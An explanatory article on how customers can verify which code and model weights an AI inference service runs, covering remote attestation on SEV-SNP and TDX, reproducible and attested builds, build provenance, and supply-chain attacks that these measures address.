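# Verifiable transparency and proving which code and model an AI service runs

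## What has to be shown to know which code and model an AI service runs?

Most people and companies use large language models as a remote service. The provider runs the model on its own computers, and customers' programs send text to it and receive text back through an API (application programming interface). The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. The software that runs the model for users is called the serving stack. It consists of the inference engine that does the arithmetic, the GPU kernels and drivers, a proxy that receives requests, and the configuration of all of these. Verifiable transparency means giving outsiders a way to check which software and weights a service runs, so that they don't have to take the provider's word for it.

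The customer sees an address, a model name and the returned text. Some providers also return log-probabilities, which are the model's own figures for how likely each token (a word or part of a word) was. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, describes this interface as the customer's only way to see what the provider served and how much it charged. The provider's software adds the model name to each reply and could attach the same name to any other model's output. Asking the model to identify itself is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction from the provider can make it give another model's name.

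### Code, weights and answer

"Knowing what a service runs" covers three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

- **The code claim:** the service runs this software in this configuration.
- **The weights claim:** that software uses these weights.
- **The answer claim:** this particular answer came from that software and those weights, working on the prompt that the customer sent.

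A service could run exactly the software it publishes but load a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It could also load the advertised model but keep a copy of every conversation. Even a service that does neither could answer one request in ten from a different machine.

Providers have different reasons for running code other than what they claim and for running a different model. With code, the main worry is what happens to users' prompts. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes a provider or cloud company, possibly under pressure from a local authority, that sends one user's requests to a variant of the service that secretly forwards everything to a third party. The user gets the same answers as before and so sees no sign of the change.

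The most obvious motive for swapping the weights is money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, but serves the 70-billion version. The provider could also serve a quantized copy, which stores or computes the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. They add that a provider under heavy load might reroute requests to a less busy variant without intending to cheat. Resellers have the same temptation and less reputation to lose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resellers' "shadow APIs", found an endpoint sold as GPT-5 whose answers carried the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

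Providers sometimes substitute one model for another openly. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, when a request to its Fable 5 model trips a filter for sensitive content, its system passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek announced it would answer every call to its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, from 14 September 2026. Even when the provider discloses the change, a customer's program that keeps requesting the same model name gets a different model, which tests of the old model's behaviour don't cover.

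Even with the right weights in memory, a provider can economise on individual answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists a truncated context window (the service drops part of a long prompt), a smaller reasoning budget, skipped layers, and a cached answer to a similar earlier request. Each saves money, and none is noticeable in the text when used infrequently. The provider can also overcharge, because reasoning models produce hidden tokens that customers pay for but cannot count.

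Zhou and colleagues combine the weights claim, the answer claim and the bill in a definition of what they call service integrity. Write M for the model in the contract and S for whatever actually answers. For every request x in the customer's workload they require

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x)).

S(x) and M(x) are probability distributions over complete outputs, including hidden reasoning. The two sides have agreed on D, a distance between distributions, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. In the billing condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed, π is the published price, and c is the amount billed.

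This definition concerns only behaviour, so it is both looser and narrower than the three claims. A provider with a different weights file would satisfy it as long as the outputs stayed within ε, whereas a check on the file itself would fail if a single bit changed. A service that forwards every prompt to a third party can also meet both conditions exactly.

### One attested request

The most direct way to check the code claim uses a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short string of fixed length that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string, and there is no known practical way to construct two files with the same hash under the functions in current use. A hash can therefore identify a file of any size. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public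 key can check.

The hardware side starts with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system's kernel cannot read the TEE's memory, the hardware disables debugging features inside it, and the TEE can produce signed proof of what it is running. AI services mostly use a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE, for example with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. When the machine starts, the platform computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and configuration loaded into the TEE. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report containing this measurement for a distant party, who compares it with a reference value, the published measurement of the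 expected software.

One request then goes as follows.

1. The customer's program, the client, picks a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the service. It sends nothing private yet.
2. Software inside the TEE holds an encryption key pair whose secret half never leaves the protected memory. It asks the processor for a report on the nonce and the public half of that key.
3. The processor adds the measurement and signs the whole with a key unique to that chip. A certificate from the chip's maker vouches for the signing key.
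4. The client checks the signature and the certificate, and then compares the measurement with its reference value.
5. The client checks that the report contains its own nonce, and that the key in the report is the one that secures the connection it has open.
6. If everything agrees, the client encrypts the prompt and sends it.

If the client skipped the comparison with the reference value, it would know only that some program is running in a genuine TEE, and that program might publish every prompt. If it skipped the check on the key, an operator could pass along a genuine report from an honest machine but end the encrypted connection on a different one. Without the nonce, someone who had extracted the secret key from an outdated machine could keep presenting that machine's old report long after the provider had withdrawn it. The combination of these checks is usually called attested TLS,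 after the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*).

The nonce shows only that the attestation report is recent. A service with a fresh attestation can still return a cached reply unless the attested code prevents it. Song's proposal, which does not use attestation, ties a client nonce to the proof for each response to prevent replayed answers.

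*Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a working example from sol pbc, a small company whose journal application can send text, images or audio to a model on confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud. Before it sends even a login credential, the application verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the GPU, which it checks against NVIDIA's certificates. It refuses processor firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, it sends nothing, even by a less protected route. The company compiles the reference values, which determine what the application accepts, into the open-source release on the user's device, so it cannot change them without visibly shipping everyone a new release. If a client instead downloaded its reference values from the provider at each connection, the provider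 could change what the client accepts each time.

### From source code to answer

A successful check shows that a hash in a signed report matches a hash the client has. The user needs a series of further steps to conclude that the answer came from the advertised model and that nobody kept the prompt, and each step relies on trusting somebody.

| Link | What has to hold | Whom the user trusts |
|---|---|---|
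| Reviewed source | The code does what the provider promises and no more | The code's developers and reviewers |
| Source to binary | The build turned this source, and nothing else, into the program | Whoever ran the build and supplied its tools, unless outsiders can repeat it |
| Binary to measurement | The reference value belongs to this program and configuration | Whoever publishes the value and whoever ships the client |
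| Measurement to running machine | A genuine chip loaded this software and signed the report | The chip maker, its firmware, and whoever has physical access |
| Machine to weights | The software loaded the advertised weights file | The loading code, and whoever published the file's hash |
| Weights to answer | The prompt went through those weights whole, and the output came back unaltered | The serving code, and any outside service to which it passes work |

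In slides on *Runtime transparency*, Strömberg (2024) groups most of this into two pairs, the hardware with the operator who provisioned it and the software with the developer who supplied its source. On the hardware side, sources disagree about how far to trust the cloud company. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues treat it as an adversary that can slow or stop the service but cannot read or alter what happens inside the TEE. They trust it only for the code it contributes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead ask the service provider to guarantee that the hardware's signing key has not leaked and that the measurements are correct. The disagreement may depend partly on who builds the hardware. Where a cloud company supplies its own isolation system, as Amazon does with Nitro, the operator and the hardware vendor are the same firm, so it makes little sense to distrust one while trusting the other.

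If a TEE is compromised, the damage depends on how. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues distinguish a corrupt platform, which can sign a report with any measurement, from a corrupt instance, where an attacker takes over the software in one TEE but cannot change the measurement in its reports. They expect corrupt instances to be much more common, since the software inside TEEs is large and varied. An investigator can use the measurement from a corrupt instance to trace the problem to a known piece of code, but can't rely on a measurement from a corrupt platform to do this.

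A measurement may not cover the model's weights, because it includes only what the platform loaded and hashed at the start, and a service may read its weights from a disk afterwards. Shiina and colleagues note that data on disk lies outside the TEE's protection. A provider can therefore prove which code is running without proving which weights it uses. To prove both, the provider can include the weights' hash in the measured software and have that software reject any file whose hash doesn't match.

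Most of the difficulty lies in the top row of the table, because a hash does not show whether the program is trustworthy. Shiina and colleagues point out that running software in a CVM does not by itself restrict what the software sends over the network. In Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' eavesdropping case, the malicious variant arrives as a security update with the provider's genuine signature, and the TEE attests it correctly. A user who trusted no one would have to download all the source code, dependencies and build tools, review them, rebuild the program and compare hashes. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider this impossible in practice, because serious flaws survive years of expert review and services that change weekly cannot delay urgent patches until every user has reviewed them. Their alternative is to record every version in a public append-only list, called a transparency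 log, so that an auditor who later finds a bad version can show who signed it.

Users also depend on people and systems outside the attested machine. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the confidential systems that Apple, Google and Meta run, lists third-party network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among them. The protection also has to be switched on. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that a breached server at Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, was running in a developer bypass mode.

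### With and without the provider's cooperation

A customer can check attestation only if the provider runs the service in a TEE, releases the reports and publishes something to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found 30 that only the provider can put in place, including every hardware and cryptographic one. In September 2026, few customers of the large companies had any attestation to check. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered TEE-based inference through its API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented none. This has begun to change. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. Smaller firms such as NEAR AI and Venice already sell it.

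Cryptographic proofs of inference also need the provider's cooperation, but they don't require trust in a chip maker. In Song's scheme, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights and settings, a value that fixes them without revealing them. It then proves that it holds a record of a computation consistent with that commitment and with the answer, within stated tolerances. Song states that the proof does not show which GPU did the work. The proof addresses the claims about the weights and the answer, but a provider could produce a valid one and still keep a copy of the prompt. A signed receipt for each exchange takes less work to produce, but Song observes that it is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

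Testing the answers requires only ordinary access to the service. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attesting exchanges with language-model APIs, distinguishes attestation, which concerns which measured code is running, from output tests, which concern which model an endpoint appears to serve. Output tests infer the model statistically from a sample of answers. They do not establish which model produced any single reply, and they do not show what the code does with a prompt.

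A statistical comparison with answers from a trusted copy of the weights was the only defence of service integrity reviewed by Zhou and colleagues that a customer could run alone. It cannot check whether the customer was billed correctly. If the model is closed, the customer has no trusted copy and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. That may reveal a change, but it does not show which model the service was running at the start.

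## Can outsiders rebuild the software and get the measurement that the hardware reports?

If the provider alone computes the reference value, a matching measurement shows only that the machine loaded the file the provider hashed, and that file could contain anything. An outsider can learn more by building the program from its published source, calculating the expected measurement, and checking that the hardware reports the same one. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it from the same source and inputs gets bit-for-bit identical output.

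### From image to measurement

On AMD's SEV-SNP, a security processor computes the measurement while the host loads the virtual machine into memory. It handles the memory in blocks of 4 kilobytes called pages. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains how it adds each page to a running hash, the launch digest. For page i it calculates

Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(contentsᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ).

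SHA-384 is a standard hash function, Dᵢ₋₁ is the digest after the previous page, and the address is where the virtual machine will find the page. The digest after the last page becomes the measurement in the attestation report.

Each digest goes into the next, so one changed byte alters the digest for its own page and every page after it. Loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses also changes the result. The final value doesn't show where the difference is. AMD leaves the contents of some pages out of the calculation but still includes their addresses. These include a page that lists the processor's features and a page of random keys. The keys are new at each launch, so hashing them would change the measurement every time.

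The digest covers more or less of the software depending on how the host starts the machine. According to *SNPGuard* (2024), which describes an open-source attestation tool, the digest normally covers only the firmware and the initial state of the virtual processors. *SoK* (2025), a study of CVMs in public clouds, considers this too little to establish the whole machine's integrity because it leaves out the operating system and its files. The host can extend the coverage by hashing the kernel (the core of the operating system), the small file system from which the kernel starts, and the kernel's command line. It writes these hashes into the firmware before loading it, so they enter the digest with the firmware's own pages.

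To predict the measurement, outsiders also need to know what kind of virtual machine will run the software. virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, an open-source tool for calculating it, takes the software files, the number and type of virtual processors and a set of feature flags. In one of its documented examples, a machine with one processor and the command line "console=ttyS0 loglevel=7" has a measurement that begins 1c8bf2f3. Changing the 7 to a 6, which affects only how many messages the kernel prints, would give an unrelated value. Under QEMU, a common program for creating virtual machines, so would choosing a different processor model. A provider that runs one image on several kinds of machine therefore has to publish several reference values.

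Intel's TDX divides the measurement among five registers. Intel (2025) specifies that the first, MRTD, covers what the host loads while it builds the machine, and that nothing can alter it once the build is complete. The other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero, and software inside the machine can extend them after launch:

RTMR[i] = SHA-384(RTMR[i] ‖ x).

x is normally the hash of the next component to run, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to a register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value, so the result depends on every x and on their order. However, the hardware relies on the software inside the machine to supply the right x values.

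Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* shows that hardware measurements cover different software on TDX and SEV-SNP machines. On Google's TDX machines, MRTD covers the firmware, RTMR0 the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the boot loader, RTMR2 the kernel and its command line, and RTMR3 whatever the customer adds. On its SEV-SNP machines, the single hardware measurement covers the firmware and the processors' initial state but not the kernel, so an outsider could match it without checking the operating system. Google also provides measurements of the boot loader and kernel on these machines, but software, rather than AMD's hardware, attests them. Google starts every new virtual machine with its latest firmware, so a firmware change can alter the expected measurement even if the customer's image stays the same.

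### Why two builds of the same source differ

Compilers and packaging tools copy details of the build machine into their output, so rebuilding the same source on another machine can give a different result. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes the common causes. Developers of ordinary software have known about most of them for years.

| Source of variation | How it changes the output | Remedy |
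|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler or a packaging tool writes the time of the build into a file | Set a fixed time, such as that of the source commit, through the standard variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Build paths | The compiler records the directory that held the source | Always build in the same directory, or have the compiler replace the path |
| File order | Different file systems list the same files in different orders | Sort the files before processing them |
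| Archive metadata | An archive stores the time and owner of each file | Give every file the same fixed values |
| Compiler randomness | Some compilers generate random identifiers | Supply a fixed seed |
| Unpinned dependencies | The package manager fetches whichever version is newest that day | Specify the exact version and hash of every dependency |
| Embedded secrets | The build includes a private key, or creates a new certificate each time | Deliver secrets to the program after it has passed attestation |

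Solarin (2026) found in *It's Not Just Timestamps* that fixing timestamps is not enough to make most Docker containers reproducible. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and a text file called a Dockerfile holds the instructions for building it. Solarin sampled 2,000 software projects on GitHub, managed to build a container for 1,123 of them, and built each of these twice. The two builds were identical for only 30 projects (2.7%). Another 209 matched once Solarin fixed the timestamps, but the remaining 884 (78.7%) still differed. The leftover differences included system logs in 43% of the containers examined and caches or databases in 37%, many of which the Dockerfile could have deleted. Both builds ran on the same platform, so an outsider who rebuilds months later on another computer would probably get an identical container less often.

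A Dockerfile can also request a package without specifying a version, and then the same instructions produce different software over time. Nix, Bazel and Yocto are build systems that make developers declare their inputs more strictly. Nix identifies each source file, dependency and tool by its hash and builds in a sandbox that blocks access to anything undeclared. Bazel runs each build step in a sandbox, tracks the hashes of its inputs, and can also pin the compilers. Yocto assembles complete Linux systems from versioned recipes. None of them guarantees identical output. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that Nix controls the build environment, but a compiler that behaves unpredictably will still do so there.

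### Images that serve AI models

An image for serving a language model typically contains an inference engine such as vLLM, the PyTorch library, many other Python packages, and NVIDIA's software for its GPUs. Outsiders cannot compile all of this from source. NVIDIA publishes the source of its Linux kernel modules but distributes the GPU firmware and major libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN only in compiled form. A developer can still include the same compiled files in every build, so the image can be reproducible. A matching measurement then shows which version of cuBLAS the service loaded, but users have to trust NVIDIA about what that version does.

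Much the same applies to Python packages, which usually arrive as prebuilt archives called wheels. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tested two rebuilding tools on popular releases. It started with 12,180 and excluded the 1,731 that contained compiled components, which neither tool supports. Of the other 10,449, one tool produced a wheel for 68.0% and the other for 56.5%. Only 15.4% of the first tool's wheels and 19.1% of the second's were byte-for-byte identical to the published ones. These were easier cases than PyTorch and vLLM, which contain compiled GPU code and so belong with the excluded releases.

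A "reproducible image" can mean that outsiders compiled everything from source, or only that they assembled the same prebuilt packages and got the same hash. The second is much easier to achieve. It rules out changes the provider made while assembling the image, but it would not reveal a backdoor inside one of the packages.

Dietrich and White also developed a looser comparison that ignores harmless differences between two wheels. It found 60.2% and 78.9% of rebuilds equivalent to the published wheel when both had used the same source. The hardware hashes exact bytes, so even a harmless difference changes the measurement. But if the provider publishes the image it runs, an outsider can check that the image gives the attested measurement, then use a looser comparison to connect its contents with the source.

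Some of the code that runs on the GPU doesn't exist when the machine starts. Tools such as Triton compile GPU kernels (small programs for a single operation) when the service first needs them, so the compiled kernels are absent from the launch measurement. The image can still contain their source and the compiler, which outsiders can inspect. Developers could instead compile the kernels in advance and include them in the image. But these tools often time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so two builds may keep different versions unless the developer fixes the choice.

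Serving containers are also many gigabytes in size, too large to load conveniently as part of the initial memory. Developers can instead keep the container image on a disk and put a single hash of the whole disk in the kernel's command line. The kernel then checks each block of the disk as it reads it, using a Linux feature called dm-verity. A launch measurement that covers the command line therefore covers the disk too, but one stray log file among many thousands of files changes the measurement. Solarin gives the example of a Dockerfile for llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models. It starts from an NVIDIA image, upgrades all the system packages to their newest versions, and leaves the package manager's caches behind.

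*OpenPcc* (2026) compares six designs for confidential inference, including those of Apple, Google and Anthropic, and finds none that would let an outsider rebuild a complete running service from source. It proposes an open alternative that runs vLLM on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and lists reproducible builds among its properties. The comparison describes three open-source academic prototypes as reproducible "by construction". That seems too generous, because publishing the source removes none of the causes of variation in the table above.

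### A recipe for an image that rebuilds

Arko and Asad document a CVM image that their company, Confidential.ai, designed so that outsiders could rebuild it. The image is part of Kettle, a system that compiles other people's software inside a TEE and signs a record of the result (an attested build). It isn't an image for AI inference.

1. Anyone can clone the public source and run the build script, which compiles the Kettle program with StageX. StageX is a set of deterministic build tools that its developers have themselves compiled from source. The result should have the same checksum as the published program.
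2. A published recipe combines this program with a minimal operating system that contains only what Kettle needs to run builds.
3. The image contains nothing that belongs to a particular customer or job. One image, with one stable measurement for each platform, can therefore serve a whole release.
4. The outsider works out the launch measurement, which covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial file system, the system image and Kettle itself. If it equals the published value, the outsider adds it to a list of accepted measurements.

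An inference service could use the same plan and load its model weights separately if it had another way to tie them to the attestation. The first step would be the hardest to copy because much of NVIDIA's software can't be compiled from source. Kettle's own developers also made the claim that its image can be rebuilt, so outsiders' attempts on other systems are more informative.

### An attempt on 115 deployments

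Wilde and colleagues carried out the broadest such test. They collected TEE software from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces and from a GitHub list of open-source projects for SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting a single program. After removing inactive projects and products they could not buy directly, they had 115 deployments, counting versions of the same application for different TEEs separately.

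Checking a rebuild requires the source code and a measurement to compare against, either published or calculated from a released program. Only 27 deployments supplied both. The researchers followed the public instructions for these and contacted the developers when something failed. They compiled 25 and obtained a matching measurement for ten, seven from public documentation alone and three with information that only the developers had. The other 105 deployments, 91% of the total, were not reproducible.

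That 91% combines missing materials with failed rebuilds. In 88 cases the source or the reference was missing, so the researchers had nothing to test. They succeeded in 37% of the 27 cases they could test. The sample also leans heavily towards SGX and includes 31 academic projects, none of which they reproduced. The results may be a poor guide to AI services, which mostly use CVMs.

Among the 84 non-academic projects, success varied with the build system.

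| Primary build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Prebuilt Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Unspecified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but one more failure in the first row would have reduced its rate to 28.6%. Teams that choose Nix may also already care more about reproducibility. The last row probably includes many projects that published no source, which count as failures whatever tools their developers used. The table suggests that strict build systems help, but it doesn't show how much.

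The results for SEV-SNP were better than the overall figure. Without help, the researchers reproduced all four SEV-SNP deployments that supplied both source and a reference, compared with six of 22 for SGX and none of one for TDX. The sample is tiny, but it counts against the opinion of one developer they interviewed, who thought the amount of software in a CVM made reproducibility virtually impossible to guarantee.

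One of the four was Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which organisations use to run shared applications inside TEEs. The researchers first tried an older version for SGX. It compiled, but the measurement didn't match until the developers told them which directory Microsoft's automated build had used, a detail the source code didn't reveal. From version 6, CCF supports only SEV-SNP. Its documentation now has a section on reproducible builds, which was enough for the researchers to match the measurement on their own.

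Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises to keep contract data private, shows a similar change. Its SGX software includes a signature made with an undisclosed key, so outsiders can read the source but cannot reproduce the program that runs. The platform's newer virtual machine image comes with verification instructions, and the researchers matched its SEV-SNP measurement. On TDX, they matched MRTD and one of the four extendable registers. The other three differed, and the developers did not reply to a request for an explanation.

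The failures that the researchers could explain usually had mundane causes. The instructions for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX, specified Ubuntu 22.04, but the official release was built on Debian 11. Two other projects created a new certificate during every build. Nobody established the cause of 11 of the 17 failures. The researchers got the same result from one of these projects, the payment network MobileCoin, regardless of the build time, directory or file system, but it never matched the official release. Something in the original build environment must have been different, but nobody can identify it from a hash.

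Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects. Eight considered reproducibility highly important for security or a precondition for it, but only one called it a priority in their own project. Six complained of limited control over the build environment, which another team often manages. Seven understood "reproducible" differently, to mean that others could replicate published results. Half of the interviewees were academics, and few of the people invited took part, so these numbers are only suggestive. One participant said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". Another said that making an existing project reproducible had taken a full-time employee five to six weeks, which is a manageable amount of work for a company that sells confidential AI services.

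### Who would do the rebuilding?

Hardly any users would repeat a build, even if every build worked. A maintainer whose company advertises reproducibility told the researchers that customers find it important until they learn what verification involves, and then accept the claim without checking it. On this view, the five to six weeks go into a safeguard that hardly anyone uses.

Wilde and colleagues reply that a small number of skilled users can rebuild the software and publish their measurements for others. Arko and Asad likewise expect some clients to rely on a third party's signed list of accepted measurements. This answers most of the objection, because one rebuild covers every user of a version, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it. Dishonest rebuilders could report a match they never obtained, but a single honest one can expose this by publishing a mismatch. The work can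 also take little computing power. Dietrich and White ran two tools on more than 10,000 small packages in about 24 days on one Apple computer. A full serving image would take much longer to build, but there would be far fewer images than packages.

The arrangement still depends on somebody rebuilding each new release, and on clients that wait for the result or at least check it later. Urgent security fixes make this difficult. One interviewee noted that outsiders need the source of a fix to rebuild it, but that publishing the source quickly also shows attackers the flaw before every user has installed the new version. A provider can hold the source back for a few days, but no outsider can check what it is running during that time.

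## What can replace a reproducible build when the code is private or the build will not repeat?

Many companies keep their source code secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild their programs, and some builds never give the same result twice. Developers of Debian, a Linux distribution, have worked on reproducibility for over a decade, but *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2.0% of the packages in Debian's 2023 release still did not reproduce. A build that signs one of its own components usually can't repeat either, because most signature methods need fresh random numbers to keep the key safe.

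In these cases the provider can offer a signed record of the inputs and outputs of the specific build that produced the program. The record is only as trustworthy as the machine that made it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders on the company's build server swapped a source file during compilation, so customers received a backdoor in official updates even though the source repository stayed clean.

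### An attested build, step by step

An attested build runs inside a TEE, so the hardware can sign a report that links a hash of the source to a hash of the output. The prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues uses Amazon's Nitro and works with GitHub Actions, a service that builds software automatically when developers change their code.

1. A code change triggers the build. The build service starts a new TEE from a public image with a known measurement.
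2. A small supervising program in the TEE opens a sandbox, a restricted area for untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and reports their hash. The supervisor accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's own code runs.
4. The sandbox runs the build and reports the hash of the finished program.
5. The supervisor asks the hardware to sign a report containing the image's measurement, the source hash and the output hash.
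6. The service publishes the program and the report, adds the report to a transparency log, and destroys the TEE.
7. The user hashes the downloaded program and checks it against the signed report and the log.

The sandbox is necessary because the build runs whatever scripts the project contains, and it runs them after the launch measurement is complete. Without the sandbox, a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless project. The output hash needs less protection because the user compares it with the downloaded file.

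The report does not prove that the source alone determined the output, because builds in this design can reach the internet. Unless the source pins each dependency by its hash, the hardware will correctly sign a link between the source and a program containing whatever versions the build downloaded that day. The sandbox can optionally record all network traffic for later investigators.

The prototype built five of the packages that Debian could not reproduce, as well as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, without changes to their source. Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds. Building all eleven test projects took 94 minutes instead of 82, an increase of 14%. With a stricter sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, it took 134 minutes. Connecting a project typically meant changing fewer than ten lines of its build configuration. None of the tests involved an image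 for serving AI models.

### Who checks the builder?

A malicious builder could hash the right source, compile something else, and get a genuine hardware signature on the false record. Its measurement would differ from an honest builder's, but users would notice only if they knew the honest builder's measurement. If they had to get that measurement from the builder's operator, they would again be trusting an unexplained hash, one stage earlier.

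Hugenroth and colleagues recommend that the first builder image be reproducible and start from as little existing code as possible. Later images can come from attested builds. The compiler inside the image matters as much as the supervisor. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs and into new copies of itself, even when all the source code was clean. Measuring such a compiler would identify the compiler but not reveal the backdoor.

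Making one builder reproducible takes much less work than making every program it compiles reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues left making the builder reproducible for later. Arko and Asad, whose company sells confidential computing, say they have done it with Kettle's reproducible image.

Kettle writes a provenance document, a record of where a program came from and how it was built. The document contains:

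- the source commit and a hash of the source files
- the name, version and hash of each dependency
- hashes of the compiler and other build tools
- a single hash computed over all these inputs
- the hash of each output file
- details of the build, including a nonce from whoever requested it

Attestation reports on SEV-SNP and TDX have a 64-byte field that software inside the CVM can fill. Kettle sets it to

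report data = SHA-256(provenance document) ‖ nonce.

The processor signs this field together with the launch measurement, so the attestation report also serves as the document's signature, and the CVM holds no separate signing key that an attacker could steal.

The user's software then checks that the report carries a valid AMD or Intel signature, an accepted Kettle measurement and the expected nonce. It hashes the provenance document and compares the result with the hash in the report, then hashes the program and compares the result with the hash in the document. It also has to check that the document names the right repository, because a malicious copy of the project, built honestly, would pass the other checks.

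Kettle can also build private source code. The customer checks the attestation of a newly started CVM before sending it the source, as a client would before sending a prompt, so the machine's operator never sees the code.

Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad plan to add one but say that the cryptographic chain holds without it. That seems too confident, because a malicious build script that took control of the CVM could request a report on a false document. A smaller weakness is that Kettle relies on Git's source hashes, which use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have constructed collisions (different files with the same hash). Arko and Asad argue that recording both the commit and the file tree makes this harder to exploit. But Git derives both values from the hashes of individual files, so replacing a file with a colliding one would leave both unchanged.

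### Signatures from an ordinary build service

Most build services run outside TEEs and sign their own records. On GitHub, for example, each build can obtain a token that identifies its repository, commit and run. An outside service such as Sigstore, a public software-signing project, exchanges the token for a signing certificate, and the build uses the certificate to sign a statement about its output (Arni, 2025). Anyone who accepts the statement trusts GitHub and the certificate's issuer.

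Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, grades provenance, the evidence of how software was built. According to SLSA's *Build*, level 1 provenance exists but is "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 2 requires a signature from a hosted build service, and level 3 requires a hardened service that protects against tampering during the build. Arko and Asad aim for level 3 with hardware enforcement, while Hugenroth and colleagues suggest a new level 4 for attested and reproducible builds. A level 3 label therefore doesn't tell customers whether they are relying on a chip or a build company for the signature.

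Tinfoil, which sells private AI inference, combines a signed build with hardware attestation. It commits a configuration file to a public GitHub repository, and the file lists hashes of the firmware, the CVM image and the model weights. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, a GitHub workflow then calculates the measurements that the hardware should report, signs them through Sigstore and publishes them in a transparency log. On each connection, the client compares the signed measurements with the attested ones.

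Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) acknowledged that users had to trust GitHub, Sigstore and the Go compiler, and said reproducible builds were still in development. Tinfoil has since made its CVM image reproducible because, according to its documentation, a log entry proves which binary GitHub built but not that the binary matches the source. Clients still rely on the signature, while auditors can rebuild the image.

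A client that checks only which repository a release came from accepts any current release with valid provenance. Someone who gained the ability to publish releases there could get a genuine signature on malicious code. Tinfoil now lets customers restrict some of its client tools to one release, but this feature is still in beta.

### Who could forge the evidence?

GitHub, or an intruder who controlled its build machines, could sign a false statement about an ordinary build. So could malicious code that got into the build. This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers' code entered the release process through a poisoned cache, took the identity token from the machine's memory, and published 84 malicious packages, all with valid provenance naming the correct repository and workflow.

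The SANS Internet Storm Center calls this the first documented attack on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, in which malware had valid level 3 provenance. It concludes that the provenance proves only that TanStack's pipeline built the packages. The provenance may not prove even that, because the attackers' code bypassed the workflow's normal publishing steps.

An attested build would have removed the reusable token, and Kettle checks cached files against expected hashes. But the hardware could still have signed an accurate record of a malicious build if the project's own build instructions had loaded unchecked files from the same cache.

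Ordinary provenance does help against a cruder attack. *Supply Chain Security* (Dai, 2026) describes how attackers stole a publishing key for LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and uploaded malicious versions directly. Provenance would have let users see that these versions had not come from a GitHub build. But Dai found provenance on only about 12% of the 50 most downloaded npm packages.

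An attacker who steals the chip's signing key can forge an attested build by signing a report for a build that never took place. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted such keys by intercepting memory traffic with equipment costing under $1,000. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attested builds are harder to attack than secrets in a TEE, because the attacker has to interfere while the build is running. A stolen key removes this advantage, since the attacker no longer needs to interfere with a running build. Imamura therefore advises against letting developers host their own builders and recommends that a neutral cloud company host them.

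Once somebody discovers such a compromise, the chip maker can revoke the affected version and developers can rebuild on repaired machines. Imamura points out that if a build doesn't repeat, rebuilding will produce a different measurement, so the provider must also redeploy the service. The projects that most need attested builds are the ones that face this extra work.

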